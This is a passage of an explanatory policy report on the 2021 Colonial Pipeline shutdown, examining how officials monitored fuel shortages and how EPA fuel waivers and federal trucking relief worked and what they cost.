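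Faster publication would have solved only part of the problem. The survey counts gasoline at refineries, in pipelines and at large terminals, but not in filling stations' tanks. Gasoline stuck in a stopped pipeline still counts as stock, even though no terminal can draw on it. The survey also groups stocks into large regions, so the Lower Atlantic figure combines states that relied heavily on Colonial, such as North Carolina, with Florida, which did not.

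The Energy Department's situation reports were much more current. The eighth was dated 15 May and the ninth 16 May, so the department had probably issued one a day since 8 May. According to the *Daily Operations Briefing* (2021), a morning summary by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the eighth report listed two ships that had reached Baltimore and Norfolk, a planned cargo of 200,000 barrels from Louisiana to New Jersey, and barges on their way to Nashville. FEMA also noted that 370,000 barrels of gasoline had arrived at Yorktown, Virginia, on 14 May. That is about a quarter of what Line 1 can carry in a day.

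Officials relied on GasBuddy, a private company whose app collects reports from drivers, to track shortages at filling stations. On 13 May, FEMA cited the company's website when it reported that nearly 68% of North Carolina's stations had no fuel. FEMA used GasBuddy again on 17 May for an estimate that 41% of stations across the affected area were out of gasoline. Federal emergency planners already knew of GasBuddy, which had taken part in a 2019 workshop on fuel shortages sponsored by the Energy Department, according to NEMA and the National Association of State Energy Officials (NEMA and NASEO, 2019).

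The figures were sometimes inconsistent. The same FEMA briefing on 13 May reported that about 1,800 stations had run out in seven states, including North Carolina and Virginia. It also gave an outage rate of nearly 52% for Virginia, which it attributed to CISA. North Carolina has almost 5,400 stations and Virginia nearly 3,900, according to GasBuddy figures published by Fortune (2021). On those numbers, about 5,700 stations were dry in the two states alone. The 1,800 was most likely an older count that nobody had updated, and an official who relied on it would have badly underestimated the shortage.

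Even current figures could mislead. On 14 May, Granholm said that about 200 stations an hour had come back into service over the previous six hours, according to Scripps News' *Colonial Pipeline Says Normal Operations Have Resumed*. At that rate, nearly 5,000 would have reopened each day. But a GasBuddy table posted on 17 May and reproduced by Transport Topics (2021) still listed 12,466 stations without gasoline. Six hours was too short to show how fast the region was recovering, and some stations probably sold out again soon after a delivery.

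### Was there a shortage on 10 May?

Early in the afternoon of 10 May, Sherwood-Randall told reporters, "Right now, there is not a supply shortage." Asked about prices a few minutes later, she said there were no supply disruptions either. Late that day, Psaki said in a statement that officials were "monitoring supply shortages in parts of the Southeast" (Lefebvre and Geller, 2021).

According to CISA's assessment of 10 May, the Energy Department expected a shutdown lasting beyond 12 May to have widespread effects on fuel supply in the Southeast and the Central Atlantic. CISA explained that the region's gasoline stocks are usually replenished every five to six days. A terminal that missed its delivery on 7 May would therefore have been running low by about 12 or 13 May.

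CISA also named the places most at risk. Nashville had no other source of supply, because a closed lock on the Cumberland River had limited deliveries by barge. Raleigh, the Hampton Roads area of Virginia and southwestern Georgia also depended heavily on Colonial. CISA said the pipeline supplied more than 70% of the transport fuel in the five states that Granholm named on 11 May, which is probably where she got her figure.

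Some of the government's information was accurate. CISA noted that airports generally store three to five days of jet fuel. By the morning of 12 May, FEMA was reporting that some airlines were refuelling outside the affected area. A day later, it reported that airlines had cancelled flights.

The forecast was less useful for gasoline because it mainly covered deliveries to terminals. CISA had warned that panic buying could make a shortage worse, but nobody could predict when it would start. On 11 May, one day before the Energy Department's forecast date, 8.5% of North Carolina's stations and 7.7% of Virginia's had already run out. Two days later, about 68% of North Carolina's stations were out. FEMA's summary on the morning of 11 May still listed no effects on fuel supply, although it mentioned that North Carolina's governor had declared an emergency.

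Sherwood-Randall's statement was defensible if she meant the region's total stocks. Ernie Barsamian, who runs a clearinghouse for fuel storage, told S&P Global that most terminals should have 10 to 15 days of supply. But a region can have plenty of gasoline at its terminals and very little at its filling stations. In an example from the same article, 30 million drivers who each topped up from half a tank to 90% full would take about 4 million barrels from the stations. Even on 13 May, North Carolina's governor said that fuel was available in and around the state but would take time to reach the stations (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2021).

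Even when the stock data finally came, no one could have told from them that two-thirds of the stations in one state had been empty. East Coast gasoline stocks were 64.6 million barrels on 7 May. Figures that S&P Global reported for the week after the restart imply that stocks had fallen 7%, to about 60.0 million, by 14 May. That was a large drop for one week, and by 21 May stocks were further below their five-year average than at any time since January 2013.

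The White House can fairly be criticized for telling the public only the reassuring part of what it knew. CISA had marked its assessment for official use only, so most drivers had no way to learn that the Energy Department expected widespread effects if the shutdown continued past 12 May. Officials may have feared that a warning would make people rush to buy gasoline, but people did so anyway. By 11 May, Granholm was calling it a "supply crunch" while insisting that it was not a gasoline shortage.

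### How the monitoring affected decisions

The clearest example of monitoring leading to action was in Nashville. CISA reported that a closed lock had left the city with no alternative to Colonial, and by the morning of 13 May the Army Corps of Engineers had opened the lock to fuel barges. The Corps runs the lock, so it needed no waiver. By 17 May, FEMA reported that 12 barges were on their way and 16 more would follow the next weekend, but the pipeline was back in service before most of them could arrive.

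By law, EPA could waive a gasoline standard only in extreme and unusual supply circumstances, and only if the Energy Department agreed. By the morning of 11 May, less than a day after Sherwood-Randall had said there was no shortage, the two agencies had concluded that such circumstances existed. No stock figures for the shutdown existed yet, so they must have relied on the department's forecast, information from Colonial and the states, and early reports of empty stations. EPA extended the waiver to twelve states later that day, which it could hardly have done if it had waited for the weekly statistics.

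The trucking relief came even earlier, when the government was still preparing for a shortage that it said had not begun.

A Jones Act waiver required information about ships and fuel, so MARAD surveyed the available American vessels and Homeland Security consulted the Energy Department about the need for the cargo. On 11 May, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told reporters that the need for foreign ships was "not necessarily yet confirmed", according to the White House. His department approved the first waiver the next day.

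Officials had much less information about whether the fuel waivers and trucking relief were working. A reporter asked on 12 May whether fuel was reaching the places that needed it. Buttigieg said he had received "indications and feedback" that the trucking relief had made a difference. Michael Regan, the EPA administrator, said the fuel waivers were working and that the states appreciated them. Neither said how much extra fuel had arrived.

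### What has changed since 2021?

The Energy Department's public page on the incident links to the waivers, orders and press statements, but not to any review of how well the monitoring worked. Such a review would probably have examined the discrepancy in FEMA's station counts and the timing of the 10 May statement.

Most changes since then have been in how the department shares information with the states. By March 2022, CESER had begun sending state emergency contacts a monthly brief on major energy disruptions, according to the department's *State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Program* (2022). It also worked with NASEO on the department's voluntary *Energy Emergency Response Playbook for States and Territories*, which lists sources for monitoring fuel supplies, inventories and markets.

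States in the Southeast, Midwest and West also have regional groups that plan responses to fuel shortages. They meet every three months in normal times, according to NASEO, and CESER supports them. State energy offices in the Southeast had already coordinated during the Colonial shutdown. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, Virginia's energy department set up a task force that brought in energy companies to help with situation reports.

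These arrangements should help officials find the right person to call in an emergency, and a monthly brief may help them understand the risks beforehand. But they don't provide official daily figures for how much gasoline each terminal holds or how many stations have run out. EIA's stock survey is still weekly, so in a five-day shutdown officials would again have to rely on phone calls and private trackers.

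## What did the EPA's fuel waivers allow?

The waivers let companies in twelve states and the District of Columbia sell gasoline that evaporates too easily to be legal there in summer. In cities with stricter smog rules, companies could also sell conventional gasoline in place of the cleaner reformulated kind. EPA didn't order anyone to supply fuel, and a waiver doesn't transport any, so it helps only where someone already has non-standard gasoline within reach or can make some.

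### Why a terminal may have gasoline it cannot sell

Gasoline vapour helps form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, on hot sunny days. EPA therefore caps gasoline's Reid vapor pressure (RVP), a measure of how readily it evaporates, in summer. RVP is the pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), measured when a sample is warmed to 100°F in a closed container. The cap applies to terminals and other businesses upstream from 1 May and to filling stations from 1 June, and it ends on 15 September, according to EPA's *Gasoline Reid Vapor Pressure*. The later date gives stations a month to sell off their winter gasoline. The attack on Colonial came six days after the cap took effect for terminals, so there was a summer limit to waive.

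Refiners meet the summer limit largely by leaving out butane, a cheap, high-octane ingredient that evaporates very easily. The rules keep butane in gasoline to a minimum during the warmer months, according to the energy consultancy RBN Energy. Summer gasoline therefore costs more to make, and a refinery gets less of it from the same amount of crude oil.

The summer RVP limit for conventional gasoline is 9.0 psi or 7.8 psi, depending on the state and month. FUELIowa's *EPA's High Ozone Season Concludes Sept. 16* (2018) explains that EPA allows an extra 1.0 psi for gasoline that is 9% to 10% ethanol, because that much ethanol raises the RVP by about 1.0 psi. Conventional summer gasoline with this ethanol content can therefore reach 10.0 psi at the pump.

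Some cities with bad smog must sell reformulated gasoline (RFG), which has a summer vapor pressure limit of 7.4 psi and no ethanol allowance. On Colonial's route, these include Washington, Baltimore, Philadelphia, Richmond and Norfolk. Refiners make a blendstock called RBOB for these cities and one called CBOB for everywhere else.

If a tanker brings CBOB into Norfolk while the pipeline is down, the terminal may load it into trucks bound for North Carolina, which has no reformulated areas, but not into trucks bound for stations in Norfolk. It also may not add the CBOB to a tank of RBOB. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a seller who violates these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before inflation adjustments, plus whatever it gained from the violation.

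### The legal test

Congress added the waiver power to section 211(c)(4)(C) of the Clean Air Act in 2005. Some conditions on its use concern the emergency, and others limit the waiver itself. Administrator Michael Regan addressed most of them in one paragraph of EPA's *May 2021 Fuel Waiver Concerning the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown* (2021), which he signed at 7:50 a.m. on 11 May.

First, "extreme and unusual" supply circumstances in a state or region must prevent consumers from getting an adequate supply. Regan wrote that such circumstances existed and "will prevent" an adequate supply of compliant gasoline, as the worst of the outages was still two days away. Congress gave "projected temporary shortfalls" as an example of when a waiver serves the public interest, which suggests that the EPA can act before a shortage arrives, though the act could be read strictly to require circumstances that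 already prevent supply. A waiver that had to wait for most stations to run dry would also come too late to be much use.

The cause of the shortage was harder to match to the act's criteria. The act accepts natural disasters, acts of God, broken equipment at a refinery or on a pipeline, and any other event that "could not reasonably have been foreseen or prevented". Colonial had turned off working pumps, so the ransomware attack had to qualify under the last category. Regan found that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attack, but he did not say whether anyone could reasonably have prevented it.

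The omitted words matter because a second login step on the account the attackers used might well have stopped them. The omission was probably habit, since EPA used the same shortened wording in a 2026 waiver unrelated to cyberattacks. Even so, this was the weakest part of the legal case.

EPA had a stronger case under the rule that the shortage must not result from a lack of prudent planning by the fuel's suppliers. "Suppliers" most naturally means Colonial's customers, who own the fuel in its pipeline and had no control over its passwords. Refusing a waiver because of Colonial's poor security would also have punished drivers rather than Colonial. Regan did not address whether companies that depend on one pipeline should keep more gasoline in storage. A critic could still raise that question, especially since the Lower Atlantic entered the shutdown with below-average stocks.

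The waiver must also be in the public interest, and the Energy Secretary must agree to it. Regan wrote that both conditions were met, but he gave no figures for fuel stocks and did not weigh the extra smog against the extra fuel. His reasoning was thin, though he was writing on the fifth day of the shutdown, before official figures could have shown the shutdown's effect.

Even when an emergency qualifies, a waiver must cover the smallest area necessary and last no longer than needed, up to 20 days. It must apply to everyone in the fuel distribution system, and EPA must give public notice. In Florida, EPA limited the waiver to 37 northern counties, leaving out the rest of the state, which depends on ships and barges for fuel. EPA was less exact in Pennsylvania, where the second and third waivers covered the whole state although Colonial crosses only the southeastern corner.

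The 20-day limit applies to each waiver, and the clause does not forbid EPA from issuing another. Regan pointed this out on 12 May, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg* (2021), when a reporter asked whether he expected to extend the relief.

### The three waivers compared

| | First waiver | Second waiver | Third waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
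| Issued | Morning of 11 May | Later on 11 May | 28 May |
| Ended | 18 May | 31 May | 6 June |
| Area | Reformulated areas of Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and DC | Twelve states (Florida only in part) and DC | Same as the second |
| What companies could sell | Conventional summer gasoline in place of reformulated | Summer or winter gasoline, conventional or reformulated | Same as the second |
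| RVP limit | 9.0 psi, plus 1.0 psi for ethanol | 13.5 psi | 13.5 psi after ethanol |
| Mixing of conventional and reformulated | Not included | Allowed | Allowed |

The first waiver addressed the Norfolk terminal problem. According to EPA, it let companies sell conventional summer gasoline for one week in the reformulated-gasoline areas of three states and the District of Columbia. It did not help the Carolinas, Georgia or Tennessee, where many stations were running out, because conventional summer gasoline was already legal there.

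Within hours, EPA issued a second waiver that added nine states. It covered Alabama, Delaware, Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Virginia, part of Florida and the District of Columbia (EPA, 2021). S&P Global reported that the waiver allowed gasoline with a vapor pressure of up to 13.5 psi, a winter level, and let companies mix conventional and reformulated gasoline anywhere in the supply chain. Mixing helps when fuel arrives in irregular amounts by truck and barge, because a terminal can put each delivery into any gasoline tank that has room.

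Regan told reporters that the waiver would let companies use up any winter gasoline still in the region and blend butane into existing stocks. There cannot have been much winter gasoline left at terminals, which were supposed to have switched to summer gasoline by 1 May. Refiners could have made more, but they would have had no way to ship it from Texas or Louisiana. Fuel waivers are better suited to a hurricane that shuts refineries, when looser fuel standards let the refineries still running make more gasoline. Anderson (2021), in *NACS Works With U.S. Agencies on Fuel Waivers*, similarly argued on behalf of fuel retailers that the shutdown was more of a transport problem than a hurricane would be.

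The waivers had more potential to help once the pipeline was running. Energy analysts cited in *Biden lifts some gasoline mandates to address fuel shortage* (Dlouhy, 2021) expected the waivers to let refiners and blenders send more varieties of gasoline to places with shortages.

A federal waiver also does not override state law. In EPA's *May 28, 2021, Third Fuel Waiver Concerning Conventional and Reformulated Gasoline* (2021), Regan reminded the governors that state and local authorities might have to lift their own requirements.

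### Why renew a waiver after the restart?

Regan signed the third waiver on the Friday before Memorial Day, 16 days after Colonial began restarting the pipeline and 11 days after it reported normal flows. He gave no new reason and repeated the findings of 11 May almost word for word, including that the emergency "will prevent" an adequate supply. He did not mention that the pipeline was working again.

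The Clean Air Act requires every waiver to include a transitional period in which wholesalers and retailers can work through their stock. The first waiver let companies keep selling any conventional gasoline that was in the distribution system when the waiver ended, until it ran out. The third waiver had a narrower rule. From 7 June, nobody could put non-standard gasoline into a terminal tank that supplied trucks, but terminals and stations could sell whatever their tanks already held.

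Gasoline still in the pipeline is a better explanation. Fuel can take up to three weeks to reach Colonial's northern end. If the second waiver had ended on similar terms, a terminal could not have accepted non-standard fuel that arrived on 1 June, even if a refiner had lawfully put it into the pipeline in mid-May. An extra week would have let those batches arrive. The summer limits were also due to take effect at filling stations on 1 June, the day after the second waiver expired, which may be why Regan specified what retailers could do.

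EPA had a reasonable case for another week but didn't present it. It could also have cited East Coast gasoline stocks, which were still unusually far below average on 21 May. That is decent evidence that supply was still unusual, though not obviously "extreme".

### How much gasoline could butane add?

Regan said that blending butane into existing stocks could increase the gasoline supply "by up to 5 percent". A rough calculation suggests that the 13.5 psi limit would have allowed a larger increase.

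EPA has a simple formula for working out how much butane to add to a gasoline sample to restore its original RVP. It takes the average of the two RVPs, weighted by volume, and counts butane as 51.6 psi. The same method works for a terminal that holds 10,000 gallons of CBOB at the summer limit of 9.0 psi. The 13.5 psi cap applied after ethanol, and ethanol adds about 1.0 psi, so the terminal could raise its blendstock to 12.5 psi. If *z* is the number of gallons of butane:

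(10,000 × 9.0 + *z* × 51.6) ÷ (10,000 + *z*) = 12.5

90,000 + 51.6*z* = 125,000 + 12.5*z*

39.1*z* = 35,000

*z* ≈ 895

The terminal could add about 895 gallons of butane, or 9% of its starting volume. Regan's figure of 5% would be 500 gallons. That would bring the blendstock to about 11.0 psi and the finished gasoline to about 12.0 psi, well inside the limit.

He did not explain his figure, but there are good reasons for a lower one. The formula assumes that RVP blends linearly. EPA's *How is the RVP and distillation non-linearity handled?* (1994) supports that assumption for hydrocarbons such as butane. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Aromatics increase rvp blending value* reports tests on 18 blends in which a similar assumption of ideal behaviour underpredicted RVP by as much as 3.1 psi. An error half that size would bring the 9% down to about 5%. A terminal also needs a supply of butane and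 the equipment to blend it safely.

A separate regulation also forbids blending butane into summer reformulated gasoline (RFG) or RBOB that a refiner has already certified. EPA expressly kept that ban in the first waiver and did not list it among the rules it lifted in the third. Regan's 5% figure therefore applied most clearly to conventional gasoline.

Even 5% everywhere would have been a modest amount. In the Lower Atlantic, 5% of the gasoline in stock on the morning of the attack was about 1.2 million barrels, less than Line 1 can carry in a day.

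### What did the waivers cost in air quality?

The extra pollution comes mostly from evaporation. A car has a canister that traps vapour from its fuel tank, and manufacturers design and certify the system using gasoline with a vapour pressure of 9.0 psi. EPA warned in a 2024 rule that more volatile gasoline may overwhelm the canister, letting vapour escape mostly uncontrolled. The waivers allowed 13.5 psi in late May and early June, when the region is already hot.

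Regan said on 12 May that EPA did not anticipate air-quality problems, because the waivers were limited in area and duration. He gave no estimate of the additional emissions. The harm was probably small, since 13.5 psi was an upper limit and little winter gasoline was available that could reach it. But nobody can calculate the actual harm without knowing how much non-standard gasoline companies sold and how volatile it was, and the waivers did not require companies to report how much they sold.

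### The ethanol industry's request

Ethanol producers saw E15, gasoline with 15% ethanol, as another way to stretch the supply. Ordinary gasoline, called E10, is about 10% ethanol. Ninety gallons of blendstock make 100 gallons of E10 or about 106 gallons of E15, so switching to E15 adds nearly 6% to the volume. However, ethanol contains less energy than gasoline, so drivers get slightly fewer miles per gallon.

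On 11 May the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, asked Regan to suspend some of the sampling and retail rules for E15 and to adopt at once proposed changes to the rules on underground storage tanks. Its president, Geoff Cooper, argued that stations that had never sold E15 could then start immediately, according to *E15 can help alleviate fuel shortages from pipeline shutdown* (Krueger, 2021). He added that ethanol plants had at least 180,000 barrels a day of idle capacity. A second trade group, Growth Energy, wanted E15 at every terminal in the affected areas and an end to restrictions on dispensing it through the same hose as E10.

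The industry was right that ethanol plants are scattered around the country and don't depend on Colonial. But their idle capacity was much more than E15 could have absorbed. A barrel of E15 contains just a twentieth of a barrel more ethanol than a barrel of E10, so using an extra 180,000 barrels of ethanol a day would have meant selling 3.6 million barrels of E15 a day, about two and a half times what Line 1 carries.

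There were also few places to sell E15. About 2,400 stations nationwide offered it, including several hundred in the Southeast, according to Growth Energy figures published by AGDAILY (2021). North Carolina alone has almost 5,400 stations. Converting more stations during the shortage would have required new labels, tank checks, and blendstock to mix with the ethanol, and the region lacked blendstock. EPA's third letter did not waive any of the rules the industry had asked it to lift.

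### How EPA has used the clause since

Ethanol producers benefited much more from the waiver clause after the Colonial emergency. In July 2021 a federal appeals court struck down a 2019 rule that had given E15 the same 1.0 psi summer allowance as E10. The ruling kept stations in roughly two-thirds of the country from selling E15 in summer, according to *EPA Extends Emergency Waiver for E15 Fuels*, an article from the convenience store trade group NACS. EPA restored the allowance in 2022 with a 20-day emergency waiver that it renewed all summer.

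EPA's *Fuel Waivers* lists seven nationwide E15 waivers for each summer from 2022 to 2025, which together ran from 1 May to 15 September each year. EPA also continued to use the clause for particular breakdowns. It waived volatility limits in four Midwestern states after a refinery fire in Indiana in 2022, and again in 2024 after tornadoes cut power to a refinery near Chicago. These cases are much more like the Colonial shutdown than the E15 waivers are, because a specific failure cut supply in a specific region and the waiver ended within weeks.

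The grounds for the E15 waivers were looser. In April 2024, EPA (2024) cited refinery outages, combined East and Gulf Coast stocks about 5% below average, and gasoline demand about 1% above its seasonal norm. A year later, EPA's *May 21, 2025, E15 Reid Vapor Pressure Fuel Waiver* (2025) cited "global conflicts in multiple regions". An agency can defend any one of these findings, but it is much harder to argue that unforeseeable events happened to begin by 1 May and last until mid-September four years in a row.

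Several Midwestern governors had asked EPA to remove the E10 allowance in their states, which would have put E10 and E15 under the same stricter limit starting in the summer of 2025. Fuel companies spent money preparing for the change. AFPM, which represents refiners, objected that the governors then asked for an emergency waiver from it days before the season began. EPA granted the waiver in seven states, according to NACS's *EPA Issues Emergency Waiver for E15 Summer Sales*. AFPM's members have money at stake, but its argument is sound. If suppliers expect a waiver every spring, those that invest in making compliant gasoline lose out to those that wait.

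EPA went further in 2026, after Iranian attacks on tankers all but closed the Strait of Hormuz. It waived the federal summer limits nationwide and allowed a single national gasoline standard of 10 psi for fuel with 9% to 15% ethanol. It also stopped enforcing individual states' special gasoline recipes and lifted the ban on adding butane to reformulated gasoline, which it had kept in May 2021. In *National Fuel Waiver to Create Single National Gasoline Pool* (2026), EPA concluded that the whole country was the smallest area necessary. It said it would keep issuing new waivers until the emergency ended, and it renewed the national standard through August. From 1 September it waived the summer limits altogether, two weeks before they would normally have ended. Separate waivers for diesel in Texas and Arctic Alaska ran until 3 December.

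The closure of the strait was an emergency, unlike some of the earlier grounds. About a fifth of the world's petroleum had passed through it in early 2025. EPA also had a good argument about timing, because switching to summer gasoline would have reduced supply just as the world was losing oil. EPA had also lifted the summer limits nationwide for 20 days in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

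The Clean Air Act allows fuel waivers for shortages in "a State or region of the Nation" that prevent consumers from getting enough fuel. In May 2026, national gasoline stocks were 5% below their five-year average. Stocks in the Lower Atlantic were 9% below average a week before the 2021 attack on Colonial, and nobody was calling that an emergency at the time.

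## What did relief from trucking rules change?

The Department of Transportation let fuel-truck drivers work longer days and enabled ten states to allow heavier trucks on Interstate highways. These steps let existing drivers and trucks move more gasoline over longer distances, but they could not add drivers, who were already in short supply before the attack.

### One driver's day

Federal hours-of-service rules limit how long truck drivers may drive and be on duty. After ten hours off, a driver hauling goods may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, according to FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025). Time spent loading or queuing counts towards the 14 hours. Drivers also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, without first taking a long break.

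Suppose a driver normally collects gasoline from a terminal 40 miles from the filling stations. The drive takes an hour each way, and loading and unloading take an hour and a half in total. If that terminal runs out, the driver may have to go to a port 150 miles away, which takes three hours each way.

| | Terminal 40 miles away, normal limits | Port 150 miles away, normal limits | Port 150 miles away, limits lifted |
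|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round trip | 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Round trips in a day | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours at the wheel | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Hours on duty | 14 | 7.5 | 15 |

The longer journey cuts the driver's deliveries from four to one. Lifting the limits raises that to two, because a second round trip takes the driver just past both the 11-hour and the 14-hour limits. Under the normal rules, the driver could still deliver the second load but would run out of hours on the way back and have to rest for ten hours at the roadside. Local fuel trucks usually have no bunk, so few companies would plan a day that way.

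Without the relief, the 70-hour weekly limit would have restricted drivers during the recovery. A driver working 15-hour days reaches that limit on the fifth day, and the region needed extra deliveries for much longer.

The average filling station sells 5,300 gallons a day and most can store at least 10,000, a retail trade group told S&P Global. At that rate, one extra truckload of 10,000 gallons would last nearly two days. The group also said panic buying had raised demand as much as fivefold in some places, which would cut that to about nine hours.

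### How FMCSA lifted the limits

A federal regulation, 49 CFR 390.23, suspends many truck safety rules for drivers helping in an emergency. In 2021, a declaration by the president or a governor triggered up to 30 days of relief, and one by a local official up to five days, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Emergency Response Factsheet* (2021). Regional officials of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) could also declare an emergency if they judged that it justified an exemption.

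FMCSA had to meet a much easier test than EPA did for a fuel waiver. It did not need the Energy Secretary's agreement or a finding that drivers could not get enough gasoline, which helps explain why it acted two days before EPA. Three of its regional administrators signed declaration 2021-002 on the afternoon of Sunday 9 May.

The declaration suspended Parts 390 to 399 of the federal trucking rules. Part 395 limits drivers' hours. The other parts include rules on drivers' qualifications, vehicle inspections and required equipment, and Part 392 forbids driving while ill or exhausted.

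FMCSA also listed the rules that remained in force, which covered drug and alcohol testing, commercial driving licences, insurance, hazardous materials, and size and weight. These rules all sit outside Parts 390 to 399, so the regulation had never allowed FMCSA to suspend them this way. A company or driver under an order to stop operating could not use the relief. The declaration formally lifted the ban on driving while exhausted. FMCSA's *Part 390 § 390.23 Relief from regulations FAQ001* (2020) told drivers to use good judgment and stay off the road when tired, but this guidance was not binding.

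#### Who could use the relief

The relief covered drivers giving "direct assistance", which meant carrying gasoline, diesel, jet fuel or other refined products into the affected states because of the shutdown. The declaration included shortages caused by a partial shutdown or by running the pipeline manually, so the relief did not end when Colonial restarted a few lines. According to FMCSA's general guidance, the relief applied in every state along the driver's route, even those the declaration did not name, so a truck could come from well outside the Southeast.

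Drivers lost the relief when they took an unrelated interstate load or when their company sent them elsewhere to begin ordinary work. They could still return empty to base without following the suspended rules. Drivers who had worked 14 hours, counting emergency and ordinary work together, had to take ten hours off before going back to normal work. But the declaration set no maximum hours for drivers who kept hauling emergency fuel.

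### From 17 states to ten

The first declaration covered 17 states and the District of Columbia. On 11 May, FMCSA's *Amended Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) added West Virginia and changed nothing else of substance. FMCSA amended the declaration again on 12 May, probably to add Connecticut, which appears in a list of covered states that the American Trucking Associations published the next day.

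On 4 June, four days before the relief was due to end, FMCSA extended it to 18 June for Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas. FMCSA said emergency conditions there "have not abated" but gave no figures for fuel stocks or empty stations. By then, Colonial had been moving fuel at normal levels for 18 days. EPA let its last fuel waiver expire on 6 June.

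The order also shows signs of haste, as one clause refers to relief efforts "related to COVID-19", evidently left over from the agency's pandemic order. FMCSA did not explain why the relief should last two more weeks, though there may have been a good case for it in places where stations were still catching up. Fuel sellers had wanted longer driving hours anyway. In the spring of 2021, four trade groups asked FMCSA for an hours waiver on the ground that fuel deliveries were essential during the pandemic, according to Bulk Transporter's *NTTC enters national spotlight amid summer gasoline shortage scare*. One of the four, the truck-stop association NATSO, later listed the Colonial relief among its lobbying successes.

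The extension was stricter than the original declaration. It kept the ban on driving while exhausted, along with the rules on phones, speed limits and unsafe vehicles. Drivers had to log their hours. Companies had to give any driver who asked for rest at least ten hours off, and had to report any serious crash to FMCSA within 24 hours. None of these conditions would have stopped the driver in the example from making a second trip, so FMCSA could have included them on 9 May with little effect on fuel deliveries.

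### Heavier trucks

The normal limit for a loaded truck on an Interstate highway is 80,000 pounds. Gasoline weighs a little over 6 pounds a gallon, so a tanker that weighs 26,000 pounds empty can carry about 8,700 gallons. With a 90,000-pound limit, the same truck can fill a 10,000-gallon tank and deliver 15% more fuel for the same driving time. With both kinds of relief, the driver in the example could deliver 20,000 gallons a day from the distant port, compared with about 35,000 from the local terminal in normal times.

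States can issue permits for overweight trucks on their own roads. On Interstates, federal law normally stops them from doing so for loads that a company could split between several trucks, such as gasoline. But for 120 days after the president declares a major disaster in a state, 23 USC 127(i) lets that state issue special permits to overweight trucks delivering relief supplies.

The White House and the Transportation Department decided that ten states could use existing declarations for other disasters, even though President Biden had not declared the pipeline shutdown a major disaster. The states were Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia. Maryland's period would end first, on 4 June, and Virginia's last, on 7 September, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT Announces Additional Measures to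 Help States* (2021). Counting back 120 days from 7 September puts Virginia's declaration on 10 May, the day before the announcement.

This clever use of the law saved time, but it made the relief depend on which states had recently had a storm or another disaster. South Carolina was not among the ten, although it relied heavily on Colonial and had a port at Charleston where tankers could unload. Mississippi, which is close to the Gulf Coast refineries, was on the list.

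Each state also set its own limits. American Trucking Associations' *Colonial Pipeline Updates* (2021) listed these for the week of the shutdown:

| State | Maximum loaded weight | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 100,000 pounds | Five or more axles; permit; federal limits on weight per axle group still applied on Interstates |
| Florida | 90,000 to 95,000 pounds, depending on route | Five or more axles; permit |
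| Georgia | 95,000 pounds | Five or more axles; permit |
| New Jersey | 88,000 pounds | Five or more axles; permit |
| North Carolina | 90,000 pounds | Separate limits for each axle or pair of axles |
| Virginia | 90,000 pounds on five axles, 100,000 on six or more | Permit needed for Interstates |

A truck loaded to Georgia's limit would have been 5,000 pounds too heavy for North Carolina. Federal officials were trying to get the states to align their rules, according to Luczak's *USDOT Responding to Colonial Pipeline Disruption*. The trucking association noted that states outside the ten could allow heavier relief trucks to pass through, which would have reduced the problem for long journeys. A company still had to check every state on the route, and often apply for a permit, before it could load the extra gasoline.

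### Could trains have helped?

The Federal Railroad Administration asked rail companies how much fuel they could carry inland from the ports and whether the agency could help them carry more. Luczak reported on 11 May that the survey was under way. Colonial began restarting the pipeline the next day, and there is no sign that the survey led to extra fuel trains.

Rail was unlikely to help in a stoppage of a few days. Someone has to find suitable tank cars, fill them at a port and empty them at an inland site with the right equipment and storage, and trucks still have to make the final deliveries. The survey might have been much more useful in a shutdown of several weeks, since one train can replace many long truck journeys.

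### The shortage of drivers

In spring 2021, National Tank Truck Carriers (NTTC), the trade group for tanker companies, estimated that 20% to 25% of tank trucks were parked. Many had no driver. Gasoline demand had collapsed early in the pandemic, and trucking companies had laid off drivers, some of whom retired. A Washington-area fuel hauler told WUSA9 during the shutdown that others had found easier work hauling freight.

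Replacing tanker drivers was slow. Driving schools and licence offices had closed for part of the pandemic, and Bulk Transporter reported that a new federal database of failed drug and alcohol tests had sidelined nearly 50,000 drivers across the trucking industry. Tanker drivers also need more training than most truck drivers, because sloshing liquid makes the truck harder to control and the cargo can explode (Michigan Public, 2021).

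FMCSA's relief rightly left the licence requirements in place. Putting inexperienced drivers in charge of 10,000 gallons of gasoline would have been reckless, even to shorten a disruption of a week or two. But the relief could therefore only allow more hours from people who were already driving. Ryan Streblow, NTTC's interim president, told S&P Global on 12 May that the fuel shortage would be "less of an issue" if companies had enough drivers.

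Tanker companies have some reason to stress a driver shortage, since doing so helps them recruit and justify higher rates. Their estimate is still hard to dismiss, because NTTC did not use it to ask for looser rules. That spring, NTTC had told FMCSA that it did not support an hours waiver as a solution to the shortage, because it would not sacrifice safety to deliver fuel faster.

Some companies may not have used the relief. When propane sellers asked for a winter exemption in 2025, NTTC told FMCSA that its members were "unwilling to accept the legal and insurance risks" of an hours exemption. An exemption protects a company from penalties under the hours rules, but it doesn't stop crash victims from suing over a driver who had been at work for 16 hours. If tanker companies felt the same way in 2021, drivers made fewer extra trips than the relief allowed.

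### Did the longer hours cause crashes?

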